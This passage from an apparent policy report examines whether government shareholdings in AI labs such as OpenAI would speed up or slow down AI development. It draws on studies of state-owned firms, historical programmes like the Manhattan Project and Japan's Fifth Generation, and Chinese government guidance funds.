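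The second effect can be large. If lenders will finance 60% of a data centre, OpenAI and its partners need $4 billion of their own to build one that costs $10 billion. If a federal guarantee persuades lenders to finance 90%, the same $4 billion supports $40 billion of construction. The guarantee can look free because the government spends nothing at first, but the government must cover the guaranteed losses if a borrower defaults.

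Dataconomy (2025) reported that Friar withdrew the remark almost at once, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied the point. The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place." Altman said in a statement carried by Tom's Hardware that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Unnamed officials confirmed that the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

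The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that OpenAI urged the White House to offer grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. OpenAI also asked for a tax credit meant for chipmakers to cover more of the AI supply chain, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). OpenAI may want cheaper capital for the whole industry without expecting a rescue for itself, but such programmes would leave taxpayers sharing the losses if demand for AI fell short.

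### Would a shareholder government rescue a lab?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and another White House official about two weeks after Friar's remark. She warned that AI companies could borrow so much that the government would have to save them to protect the economy, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). When the administration began discussing shares in the labs, she argued that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue them if things went wrong and to go easy on safety rules in the meantime, according to Quartz.

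The financial part of that incentive is weak when the stake is small. Suppose a lab needs a $50 billion grant to survive, after which its existing shares would be worth $40 billion. A government with a 5% stake would save $2 billion of its own investment by spending $50 billion. Even with 50%, it would save only $20 billion. Protecting the stake might justify smaller favours, such as a contract or a delayed rule, but not a rescue on this scale. The government would need other reasons for that, such as fear of a wider financial crisis or of losing an important technology.

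In 2008, fear of a wider crisis was enough to make the US government rescue companies it did not own. It held no shares in AIG or General Motors until it received them as part of the rescues. The same year it took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with private shareholders. Investors had long lent to them at low interest rates because they assumed the government would cover their debts if necessary. They were right, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion.

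Ownership may still change what lenders expect. In *Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (2015), Ginka Borisova and colleagues examined the interest that companies in dozens of countries paid on their bonds between 1991 and 2010. Companies with government shareholders generally paid more than others, perhaps because lenders feared political interference. But they paid less during financial crises and when they were likely to be in distress. This fits Warren's argument, since lenders seem to have expected help when companies needed it. The lower rates may also partly reflect which companies governments chose to buy, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

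Sacks's answer works best if one lab fails while the others are healthy. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Mallaby likewise doubted that losing OpenAI would matter much to a country with several leading labs. But a fall in demand for AI would hurt all the labs at once, along with the lenders that had financed their data centres. The equal stakes in every lab that Altman proposed would then all lose value, and the government could not rely on a healthy competitor to replace a failed one.

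Politicians would also have to answer to voters for a rescue. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* (2026) reported that progressive members of the House of Representatives urged Congress on 28 October 2026 to reject any bailout of AI companies. A public stake could make voters more hostile to a rescue if they thought it meant spending more of their money on a firm that had already lost some, or more willing to accept one if they expected a dividend.

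### When private investors tire

So far, private investors have covered OpenAI's losses without a federal stake or guarantee. As long as they are willing to pay, a government shareholder would add little to the money available, and not having one does not slow the company down.

Investors may be losing patience. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to no more than $20 billion. Some investors reduced their planned investments, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The round had reached $15 billion by mid-November. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* attributes the change in mood to worries about spending on data centres and new obstacles to building them after the midterm elections. Potential buyers of Anthropic's shares also lowered their valuations, so the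 doubts were not limited to OpenAI.

In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue (a year's sales projected from recent sales) of about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

$15 billion would cover about four months of adjusted operating losses at the third quarter's rate. That doesn't mean OpenAI will run out of money in the spring, because it has other funds and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. In March it announced a $122 billion round, although Mallaby estimated that it had actually raised only about a third of that. Sources described the autumn round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock-market listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). The company expects to list in 2027, and a successful listing would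 let it raise money from many more investors.

If private money ran short, the federal government could easily replace it. OpenAI is losing money at a rate of about $44 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of federal spending. Private investors who doubted that sales would catch up with costs would stop funding it, and OpenAI would have to train smaller models, raise its prices or merge with a competitor. A government that feared falling behind China might keep paying because it cared more about the lab's survival than about the return. It could do so through loans, guarantees or large contracts, without owning any shares.

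State backing could make a race more dangerous by keeping an extra competitor in it. In Gan's model, a race between two labs is much less dangerous than one between three, so a government that rescued the weakest of three labs would keep the race more dangerous. But the model assumes that the remaining labs don't get stronger when one fails, and they probably would, because the failed lab's researchers and computers would probably go to them.

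## Whether state-owned firms innovate faster or take more risk

A firm that expects the state to cover its losses can afford to do more research and take larger risks. It may also waste the money, or avoid anything that could embarrass a minister. Economists have studied which happens by comparing state-owned and private firms, mostly in manufacturing and utilities.

What these studies measured matters for an AI race. A firm can spend more on research and development (R&D) without producing more patents, and it can collect patents without bringing products to market any sooner. We also can't infer from its budget or speed how large a chance of disaster it would accept.

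### Spending on research

In Europe, firms with a small state shareholding spend more on research than similar private firms. *Government Share Ownership and Innovation* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe, 2022) examined 4,246 listed firms in 24 countries between 2000 and 2009, of which 1,297 had a government shareholder at some point. Those firms spent an average of $51.9 million a year on R&D, compared with $16.45 million for private firms, but they were also larger and more profitable. After allowing for such differences, and for grants and tax breaks, the researchers estimated that a government shareholder raised R&D spending by about 39%.

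The increase appeared only in firms that otherwise had trouble raising capital. Lenders probably assumed the government would back these firms, and state-owned banks seem to have lent to them more readily. Firms in which the state held a majority spent no more on R&D than private ones. They also cut R&D in the years before national elections, which suggests that politicians wanted the money for something voters would notice sooner.

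*The effects of privatization on R&D investments and patent productivity* compares 35 state-owned companies before and after nine European countries sold some or all of the companies' shares to the public between 1980 and 1997. The companies' commitment to R&D fell after the sales. However, a 2010 study by Munari and others, described by Bortolotti and colleagues, found no significant link between state control and R&D among 1,088 listed European firms. It covered only 1996, so it could not follow firms as their owners changed.

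Chinese results also suggest that state backing matters most when other money is scarce. *State Ownership and Product Innovation in China* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2017) studied 12,288 manufacturers from 2002 to 2007. Firms with larger state shareholdings spent slightly more on R&D. The estimates imply that moving from no state ownership to full state ownership raised R&D spending by at most 0.2% of sales, compared with average spending of about 1% of sales. Among 827 manufacturers listed on the stock market, the state's share made no significant difference, perhaps because those firms could raise money from investors instead.

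### Patents and new products

The extra research money has not reliably produced more inventions. State-backed firms in the European sample spent $3.23 million on R&D for each patent, while private firms spent $2.33 million. After allowing for other differences, having a government shareholder had no effect on the number of patents over the next one to three years, and later patents cited both groups' inventions equally often. Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe (2018), an earlier version of the study, reported about 10% fewer patents in state-owned firms. The higher cost per patent is the more reliable result because it appears in both versions.

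The gap is larger in China. Wei, Xie and Zhang (2017), in *From Made in China to Innovated in China*, found that state-owned firms produced 2.2 patents for every 10 million yuan of R&D between 2005 and 2007, compared with 6.5 for domestic private firms and 7.6 for foreign-invested firms. State-owned firms tend to be large, and large firms of every kind get fewer patents for their money, so size could explain the difference. The table uses the paper's totals to compare firms of similar size.

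| Firms by sales | Owner | Patents per 10 million yuan of R&D | Subsidies as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | State | 11.2 | 0.84% |
| Smallest fifth | Domestic private | 14.4 | 0.22% |
| Largest fifth | State | 1.8 | 0.27% |
| Largest fifth | Domestic private | 4.5 | 0.31% |

The gap is wider among the largest firms, so size does not explain it. Relative to sales, small state-owned firms received nearly four times as much subsidy as small private ones, but the largest state-owned firms received slightly less than the largest private ones. The comparison provides little evidence about minority stakes because it counts a firm as state-owned only if the state holds at least half the shares. A firm with a 20% state holding would usually appear as private.

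Zhou and colleagues included minority stakes in their study. They found that the share of a firm's output that came from new products first rose with the state's shareholding and then fell. The study reports a peak at a state share of about 29%, although its published coefficients imply about 34%. Both figures are uncertain because only 647 of the 12,288 firms had a minority state stake. Most of the data therefore come from firms at the two extremes, and the estimates in between depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The sample also followed the same firms throughout the period, which leaves out any that closed.

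State ownership appeared to make research less productive in the same sample. The estimates imply that extra R&D contributed about half as much to new products in a wholly state-owned firm as in one with no state shares. The difference almost disappeared in the most competitive industries, where a firm that wasted its research budget would lose customers. State-owned firms less than five years old seemed to get more from their R&D than young private firms did.

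Patents are a poor measure of invention when the government pays firms to obtain them. *Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies InnoCom, China's largest subsidy programme for industrial innovation. The programme appears to have increased the number of patents while lowering their quality. Some firms that qualified for the subsidy bought patents from firms that did not qualify.

Using a survey of Chinese employers and employees, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019) found that innovation subsidies favoured both state-owned and politically connected firms, but that connections mattered more than ownership. A private champion with political connections could therefore receive much of the support that a state-owned firm gets. Firms that received the subsidies obtained more patents in China and were more likely to introduce new products, but did not necessarily obtain more patents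 abroad.

### Is ownership itself the problem?

Private owners may direct research towards inventions they can sell. *Privatization's effects on R&D investments* (Munari and Sobrero, 2003) predicted that privatised companies would spend less on research but produce more patents for the money they spent. The literature review *Innovation in State-owned Enterprises* (Belloc, 2014) reports that studies of privatisation by Munari and his co-authors found this pattern, and that patent quality also rose.

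Habits formed under state ownership may take years to change after privatisation. *Privatization and economic returns to R&D investments* (Munari and Oriani, 2005) compared privatised companies in Western Europe with similar companies that had always been private. Investors placed a lower value on the privatised companies' research, but that value rose over time.

Belloc disputes that state ownership itself causes poor innovation. He blames weak supervision of managers, protection from competition, corruption and political interference, which often come with state ownership. Private firms can have these problems too, and a government could own a firm without creating them. He also thinks the state has advantages as an owner, because it can pay for research out of taxes, wait longer for uncertain results, and get its firms to share what they learn.

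This distinction is useful for designing a public stake, but less useful for predicting its effects. If governments usually interfere with the firms they own, a government buying shares should expect to do the same. Belloc also limits his argument to competitive industries in which the state keeps its roles as owner and regulator completely separate. An American government that owned part of OpenAI would also be deciding when the company could release its models.

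### Speed to market

R&D budgets and patent counts don't measure how long a firm takes to turn an idea into a product. The new-product measure that Zhou and colleagues used comes closer, because it rises when a firm launches products often. But it also rises when a single new product sells well, and it doesn't record whether a competitor launched first.

Which of two programmes was faster can depend on the milestone used to compare them. The Soviet Tu-144 flew before Concorde but carried passengers later. For AI, a similar comparison would need the dates on which labs began training a model, finished testing it and released it. An earlier release could reflect better research or less testing, and only less testing would be the kind of racing that worries people about state ownership.

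### Steady profits and rare disasters

Research on corporate risk seems at first to contradict the idea that state ownership encourages recklessness. In *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking*, Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar (2013) studied 381 privatised firms in 57 countries and found that they took less risk when the state kept a larger share and more when foreigners held a larger share.

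Risk here means how much a firm's profit, as a percentage of its assets, varies over several years. *Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2011), an earlier version with 190 firms, reports that when the state's share rose from 13% to 65%, the standard deviation of this ratio fell from 4.1 percentage points to 2.6, or by 37%. The paper gives the fall as 58%, which is its size as a share of the lower figure.

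Governments may prefer cautious investments because failed projects can lead to lost jobs and votes. Firms with a politician on the board also had steadier profits. But in the 2011 version, the effect of state ownership was significant only in countries with high corruption or a high risk that the government would seize profits. Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues (2019) likewise found in *Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking* that better institutions and regulation can reduce the distortions that state ownership brings to privatised banks. A state shareholder in the United States may therefore not bring the same caution.

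Even if it did appear there, steady profits would not make a company safe. Suppose a company earns 5% on its assets every year but runs a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophic accident. The chance of four years without an accident is 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so in nearly every four-year period its profits would not vary and its measured risk would be zero. A competitor that held back a dangerous product for a year of testing might lose sales one year and recover them the next, so it would look riskier.

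The political motive for steady profits can even make a firm less safe. A government that keeps an ageing chemical plant open to protect jobs avoids a sudden loss but raises the chance of an explosion. An AI accident could also mostly harm people outside the company, and little of that damage would appear in the company's accounts unless those people could make it pay.

### Governments choose what they own

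All these comparisons face a selection problem, because governments tend to buy firms that are strategic or failing. If a carmaker had little money for research before the state rescued it, a simple comparison will wrongly attribute that weakness to state ownership. Politics also affects what governments keep. Boubakri, Cosset and colleagues, in *The political economy of residual state ownership in privatized firms*, found that the political system and the limits on politicians' power helped determine how many shares the state kept in 221 privatised firms in emerging countries.

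Comparing a firm before and after privatisation controls for anything about the firm that stays constant, such as its industry. But in the 1990s several European countries sold shares in their national telephone companies while ending the companies' monopolies, so either change could have caused a cut in research.

Zhou and colleagues also matched 788 state-owned manufacturers with private firms of similar size, age, debt and industry conditions, and their results held. They then looked at 755 state-owned firms in the year before the government privatised them, and found them neither more nor less innovative than those the state kept. Matching cannot account for differences that researchers don't observe, such as a minister's private knowledge that a firm is about to make a breakthrough.

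An instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing how much the state owns, can help with hidden differences. Bortolotti and colleagues used whether a left-wing or right-wing government was in power, since this influences state ownership but should not directly change a firm's research budget. The method fails if left-wing governments also encourage research in ways the study did not control for, such as training more scientists. Boubakri and colleagues used the strength of law and order in each country. This is a weaker choice, because poor law enforcement could easily make profits less predictable whoever owned the firm.

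### From manufacturers to an AI lab

The European study of minority stakes is the most relevant to OpenAI's offer. It implies that a 5% federal stake could increase research spending if the company were short of capital, but would make little difference if private investors were still willing to fund it. OpenAI's trouble raising money in the autumn of 2026 moves it somewhat closer to being short of capital.

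The 39% estimate should not be applied to OpenAI. The state-backed firms in that sample spent about $52 million a year on R&D, whereas OpenAI's costs are about $21 billion a quarter. Lenders who trust a government to cover the smaller budget may not expect it to cover the larger one. The U.S. government also owns no large commercial bank that could lend to OpenAI as European state banks lend to their firms.

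More money might speed up an AI lab more than a manufacturer, because a lab can spend it on computing power and use that to train larger models and run more experiments almost as soon as the chips arrive. Competition between labs should also discourage waste, if the Chinese pattern holds elsewhere. But the European firms spent more for each patent without producing better ones, so a lab with a 39% larger budget may not progress 39% faster.

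The results on financial risk suggest that a stake this small would have little effect. If the relationship is linear, as the 2011 paper's model assumes, 5 percentage points of state ownership would reduce the standard deviation of returns by about 0.14 percentage points. The firms in that study had also once belonged to the state and kept managers and habits from that time, which OpenAI does not have.

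Measures of profit, patents and R&D cannot show whether a state shareholder would accept a greater chance of catastrophe than a private one. Accident records from state-owned and privately owned nuclear power stations or chemical plants would be more relevant evidence. Researchers would have to compare plants of similar age and design under equally strict inspectors, since a government that owns a plant may also decide how strictly it is inspected.

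## The argument that state ownership would slow AI down

Many opponents of state ownership expect it to make AI labs too slow rather than too reckless. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) warns that governments will be tempted to slow AI down while their countries' enemies press ahead. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the column, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that nationalisation would hand competitors the lead, because private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, claims in *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* that even a government shareholding would bring progress to "a screeching halt".

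Some people who fear AI accidents also expect state ownership to slow AI down, but they count this in its favour because slower progress would leave more time for safety research. A slow lab isn't necessarily careful, though, since a government can lose months to paperwork and then skip tests to catch up.

### Blame, pay and paperwork

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A drug regulator may face a public inquiry for approving a harmful medicine, but rarely hears from the patients who would have been helped by a good medicine that was delayed.

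Suppose an official gains 1 point of credit if a new AI model works well and loses 49 points if it causes a disaster. She should approve the model only if the probability of disaster is below 2%. A manager who owns shares in the lab might gain 10 points from success and lose 40 from a disaster, so he would accept a risk of up to 20%.

The prospect of blame makes officials cautious only while they fear an accident more than falling behind a foreign rival. If waiting brings a 10% chance that voters will blame the official for losing the lead, and she would lose 49 points for that too, she should approve the model whenever the risk of an accident is below about 12%. President Eisenhower faced this kind of blame after Sputnik, when Democrats attacked him for letting the Soviet Union get ahead.

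Public pay is a more predictable obstacle. TBPN Digest puts the pay of top AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars, while the US president earns $400,000 a year and most federal civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000. Secret work also requires security clearances, which can take many months. Foreign citizens usually cannot get them, and American labs employ many foreign researchers. Compartmentalisation, telling people only what they need for their task, makes it harder for one team to learn from another's mistakes.

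Government purchasing can be slow. In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued after Microsoft won, the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, and it signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022. By comparison, xAI, a private company, said in 2024 that it had built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

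### Why a state screens projects before they start

A state that cannot credibly threaten to stop a losing project has reason to examine projects more carefully before they begin. Qian and Xu argue in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998) that this screening delays innovation and rules out some good ideas. Maskin and Xu explain the model stage by stage in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (2001).

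Suppose a project needs $1 million for research and $4 million for development, and its results are worth $8 million on average. Half of all such projects turn out to need another $6 million, but nobody knows at the start which ones. The inventor finds out after the research stage, but the funder finds out only after paying for development.

A cheap project earns $3 million, and an expensive one loses $3 million if the funder sees it through. As with the slow projects in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a state will pay the extra $6 million to finish an expensive project because it then receives $8 million. Inventors therefore carry on with expensive projects. Several private investors may fail to agree on a further payment. An inventor who expects this gives up after the research stage, which limits the loss to $1 million. If half of 100 projects are expensive, private investors earn $100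 million in total and the state earns nothing.

The state can do better by having experts predict which projects will be expensive. Suppose the delay from this review reduces every project's net value by 10%. The table shows what each funder earns from 100 proposals, before subtracting the experts' fees, if it reviews them only when doing so raises its earnings.

| How often the experts are right | State | Private investors |
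|---|---|---|
| 95% | $122 million, with review | $126 million, with review |
| 80% | $81 million, with review | $100 million, without review |
| 60% | $27 million, with review | $100 million, without review |

The state does almost as well as private investors when experts can judge a project in advance. If the experts are right only 60% of the time, the state still prefers to review projects, but it rejects 20 of the 50 good ones and approves 20 of the bad ones.

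Qian and Xu also find that the state's disadvantage grows as research becomes cheaper. In the example, abandoning an expensive project after the research stage saves $2 million compared with finishing it. If research and development each cost $2.5 million, abandoning the project would save only $500,000, so private investors would have a smaller advantage.

According to *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992), a central funder may also start fewer projects at once. If each team independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% with five teams and 51% with two.

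Qian and Xu use the theory to explain why centralised economies did badly in computing but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Maskin and Xu note that engineers understood the physics of flight from the start, whereas computer science was still new when the Soviet Union built its first computers. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided that its industry should copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. This drew resources away from Soviet designs.

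AI development includes both exploratory work and work with more predictable results. Researchers try many ideas on small models, and even experts struggle to guess which will succeed. A large training run is expensive, but labs can partly predict its results from smaller runs of the same design. The theory therefore suggests that a state lab would be reasonably good at building a larger version of a known model and worse at discovering a new method.

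Large private companies can have the same weakness. Maskin and Xu describe work by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu suggesting that a firm that pays for a whole research project itself may find it harder to stop than if it shared the project with independent funders. In this respect, a company such as Google, which funds its AI research from its own profits, is more like a state than a start-up with many investors is. But the United States has several such companies, so a researcher whose idea is rejected by one lab can take it to another. Merging the companies into one project would remove that option.

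This kind of screening also does little for safety, because the experts in the model look for projects that will cost too much, and a cheap project can still be dangerous.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Two famous American government programmes moved very fast. A Japanese computing programme took ten years and disappointed its sponsors.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Fifth Generation |
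|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | A crewed Moon landing | Computers that reason |
| Dates | Army control in 1942, first test in July 1945 | Announced in May 1961, first landing in July 1969 | 1982–1992 |
| Approximate cost at the time | $2 billion | $25 billion | $400 million |
| Organisation | Army, with companies and universities under contract | NASA, with most spending going to contractors | A research institute staffed largely by people on loan from companies |

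The American effort to build an atomic bomb began slowly. President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's warning about a German bomb in October 1939 and set up an advisory committee on uranium, whose first grant was $6,000. In the summer of 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, discovered that the committee's chairman had locked a British report on the bomb's feasibility in his safe without showing it to the other members. The same government tested a bomb less than four years later.

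Once the government had decided to hurry, it did the opposite of what Qian and Xu would expect. It paid for three uranium enrichment methods and for plutonium reactors at the same time, because nobody knew which would work. In July 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory also gave up its plutonium gun bomb after tests showed that it would go off too early, and within weeks the laboratory had reorganised around a different method. A deadline and a feared enemy seem to have made it easier to stop failing work.

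The project also avoided some of the usual handicaps of government. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract, and companies such as DuPont built and operated factories. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, insisted on compartmentalising information, but J. Robert Oppenheimer held weekly meetings at Los Alamos where scientists from different groups could discuss their work.

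Secrecy made other sites more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making and stored it in ways that risked starting a chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos had to persuade the Army to let them explain the danger. The Army also gave people living near the first bomb test no warning, and radioactive dust fell on their land. Two Los Alamos scientists died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core, but both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so wartime haste does not explain them.

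The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence for state ownership of AI than it seems, because almost nobody in America was working on a bomb before the government paid for it. The whole project cost roughly $35 billion in today's money, less than OpenAI spends in two quarters. A government that took over the labs now would be replacing well-funded private work, so it would have much less to add.

Apollo suited a government even better, because engineers knew the laws of motion needed to reach the Moon and everyone could recognise success. NASA also saved time by testing all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight, instead of adding them one by one.

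Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in their capsule during a rehearsal on the ground. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and its hatch opened inwards. More than a year earlier, a senior NASA manager had sharply criticised the contractor's delays and poor workmanship. NASA officials were heavily blamed for the fire and, as one would expect, they redesigned the capsule and flew no crew for 21 months.

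That caution had limits while the race continued. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V to carry people, although engines had failed on the previous Saturn V flight. It did so partly because it worried that the Soviet Union would send a crew around the Moon first. In 1970, after the United States had won the race, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings as its budget shrank.

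OODA Loop's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an extract from an opinion article in The Hill, cites the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning. The commission took over the bomb laboratories after the war and put weapons ahead of electricity. But it developed weapons quickly. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, less than three years after President Truman ordered work on one, while its first full-scale nuclear power station opened only in December 1957. A nationalised AI lab might likewise be slow to release products for the public and fast to develop military systems, which matter more in a race between states.

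### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent about three years planning its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. The plan was to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored facts, using logic programming (writing software as logical rules) and specialised machines with many processors. The researchers built working prototypes, but by 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that companies had little use for specialised ones, and the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free.

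The Fifth Generation project fits Qian and Xu's theory well. Experts chose one approach in a young field before anyone could know whether it would work, and the state funded it until the end. But private investors made similar mistakes. Symbolics, an American company that sold specialised computers for AI, went bankrupt in 1993. The Fifth Generation also had only about $40 million a year, so we can't infer from its failure what a government could do with a modern lab's budget. And the project finished close to schedule, so its problem was a poor choice of direction rather than slow work.

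Although the Fifth Generation achieved little, it alarmed other governments. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing programme and planned to spend about $1 billion on it over ten years. Britain started its Alvey programme the same year, and the European Community followed with ESPRIT. These governments responded to Japan's ambitions before they had seen any results. State control of AI could therefore slow a country's own labs and still lead its rivals to speed up.

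### What a 5% shareholder can slow down

Most causes of delay in a government laboratory would not arise if the government held only 5% of a private lab. The staff would not become civil servants, the lab could buy chips without public tenders, and other investors would still decide whether to fund its next model. Qian and Xu's theory would not apply either, because it concerns a state that supplies nearly all the money. NetChoice's objection to officials in the boardroom would not necessarily apply, because a 5% stake does not automatically come with a board seat.

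A small government stake might affect pay. After the rescues of 2008 and 2009, a Treasury official limited cash salaries at General Motors and AIG, and General Motors' chief executive later complained that the limits made it harder to recruit. Those limits were a condition of the rescue money and also applied at Bank of America, which the government did not control. Still, voters might object if a partly state-owned OpenAI paid a researcher $50 million, and a lab that lost its best people to competitors would slow down quickly.

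Senator Sanders's fund, with half the votes in every large lab, falls between these cases. His commission could deliberately slow the labs by voting for cautious directors, while the labs kept private-sector pay and purchasing. This would probably do less harm to useful research than a government department's delays, because the directors could choose what to hold back.

NetChoice also predicts that regulators would protect the government's investment by passing burdensome safety rules that keep new competitors out. That could slow the industry as a whole while helping the labs the government held shares in.

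### What writers on nationalisation expect

Advocates of public AI dispute the claim that government is slow. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, proposes publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, along with utility-style regulation of private labs. It argues that these measures would increase innovation, and cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on federal research programmes. In notes on the paper, the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood called the argument too broad and asked why government involvement would make the AI industry move faster.

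Mazzucato's examples support public funding better than public management. DARPA paid for the network that became the internet, but universities and private companies did much of the work. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, also criticises government control. It expects nationalisation to bring licences and long reviews, and argues that bureaucracies are good at preserving existing procedures.

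Some AI governance researchers think the United States will probably never nationalise its labs outright, partly because officials would expect a full takeover to damage the country's lead. They instead expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains influence through contracts, security rules, board seats, limits on customers or a minority stake. The effect on speed would depend on the tool. Requiring permission for each large training run would slow a lab down, while a defence contract or priority access to chips would speed it up. A government can use most of these tools without owning any shares.

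The most detailed comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought considers merging all the Western labs or closing all but the leader. The single project would have far more computing power, but it would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. Forethought does not know which effect would be larger.

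A rough calculation suggests that the gain would be temporary. Epoch AI, another research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold each year. Merging four equal labs would quadruple the computing power available to one project, which equals about a year of that growth. If bureaucracy then slowed the project to three-quarters of its former pace, the project would lose the whole advantage after four years.

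Forethought expects that an American merger would probably lead China to speed up, and perhaps to combine its own labs. China might also try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. A larger American lead would in principle leave more time for safety work, but a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. Forethought's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that a single project would be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Cowen shares that concern, writing in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) that the biggest risk is that the government with the strongest AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

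A government's reasons for taking over AI labs would influence how fast they developed AI afterwards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that full state control in either country would depend on how the government saw the risks and on leaps in AI development. A government that seized the labs because it feared defeat would probably run them more like the Manhattan Project than the Fifth Generation. One that acted after an accident would have more reason to slow them down. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders consider a third possibility, that private investors stop funding the labs. A state-run lab might then be slower than OpenAI is today but faster than an OpenAI that had run out of money.

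When Forethought published its analysis online, one critic replied that centralisation would slow AI down massively, and that this was a reason to support centralisation. The critic pointed to nuclear fusion, where many small projects in the 1960s gave way to a few large, publicly funded machines of one type, and progress slowed. Others answered that progress slowed because fusion was difficult, and that recent start-ups have a chance of succeeding because magnets and materials have improved.

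Tom Davidson, who wrote the analysis with Rose Hadshar, accepted that people could reasonably welcome a slowdown. But he did not want bureaucracy that reduced competence generally, because he thought reducing the risks of AI would take competent work. Clearances and purchasing rules delay safety researchers too, and may delay them more than their colleagues if a government in a hurry gives its scarce clearances and chips to the people building the next model.

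## State funds and special management shares in Chinese AI companies

Chinese national and local governments own shares in thousands of AI companies but run very few of them. That makes China the closest existing parallel to a federal stake in OpenAI, although the Chinese state also has powers over private firms that Washington lacks. The state buys shares through investment funds when it wants an industry to grow. To gain a say in what a company publishes, it takes a special management share, which is usually about 1% of a subsidiary and often comes with a board seat.

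### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is an investment fund that a government seeds to draw other capital into industries it has chosen. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the usual arrangement. A ministry, province or city commits part of the money, often 20–30%, and looks for partners to supply the rest. Officials call the partners' money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and banks, so the state's real share is often larger than it looks.

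Most of these funds are limited partnerships. The investors are limited partners, who can lose no more than they put in and leave daily decisions to a general partner. This is a management company that may be private or belong to the same government, and it normally earns a yearly fee and a share of the profits. Many governments run a fund of funds, which invests in smaller funds whose managers pick the companies.

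A city usually wants local investment in return for its money. If it supplies 250 million yuan of a 1 billion yuan fund and requires the manager to invest 1.5 times its contribution locally, the manager must invest 375 million yuan in the city. If the city has no promising AI start-up, the manager can persuade one from Beijing to open a subsidiary there. When many cities do this in the same industry, they add to the kind of overcapacity that Chinese solar manufacturers suffered.

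After perhaps seven to ten years, the fund has to sell its holdings, either when a company lists on a stock exchange or to another investor or the founders. If the fund in the example sells everything for 800 million yuan, it loses 20%, and the city's part of the loss is 50 million yuan. Finance ministry rules from 2015 allow a government to give up some of its profit to attract partners, but forbid it from guaranteeing their capital.

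Officials may also have to answer for losing state assets, so fund managers often require the company or its founder to buy back the fund's shares if the company fails to list by a certain date. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that state-backed investors were among those suing founders to enforce such agreements. Because these founders may have to repay the state from their own savings, they don't have a soft budget constraint, even with a government as a shareholder.

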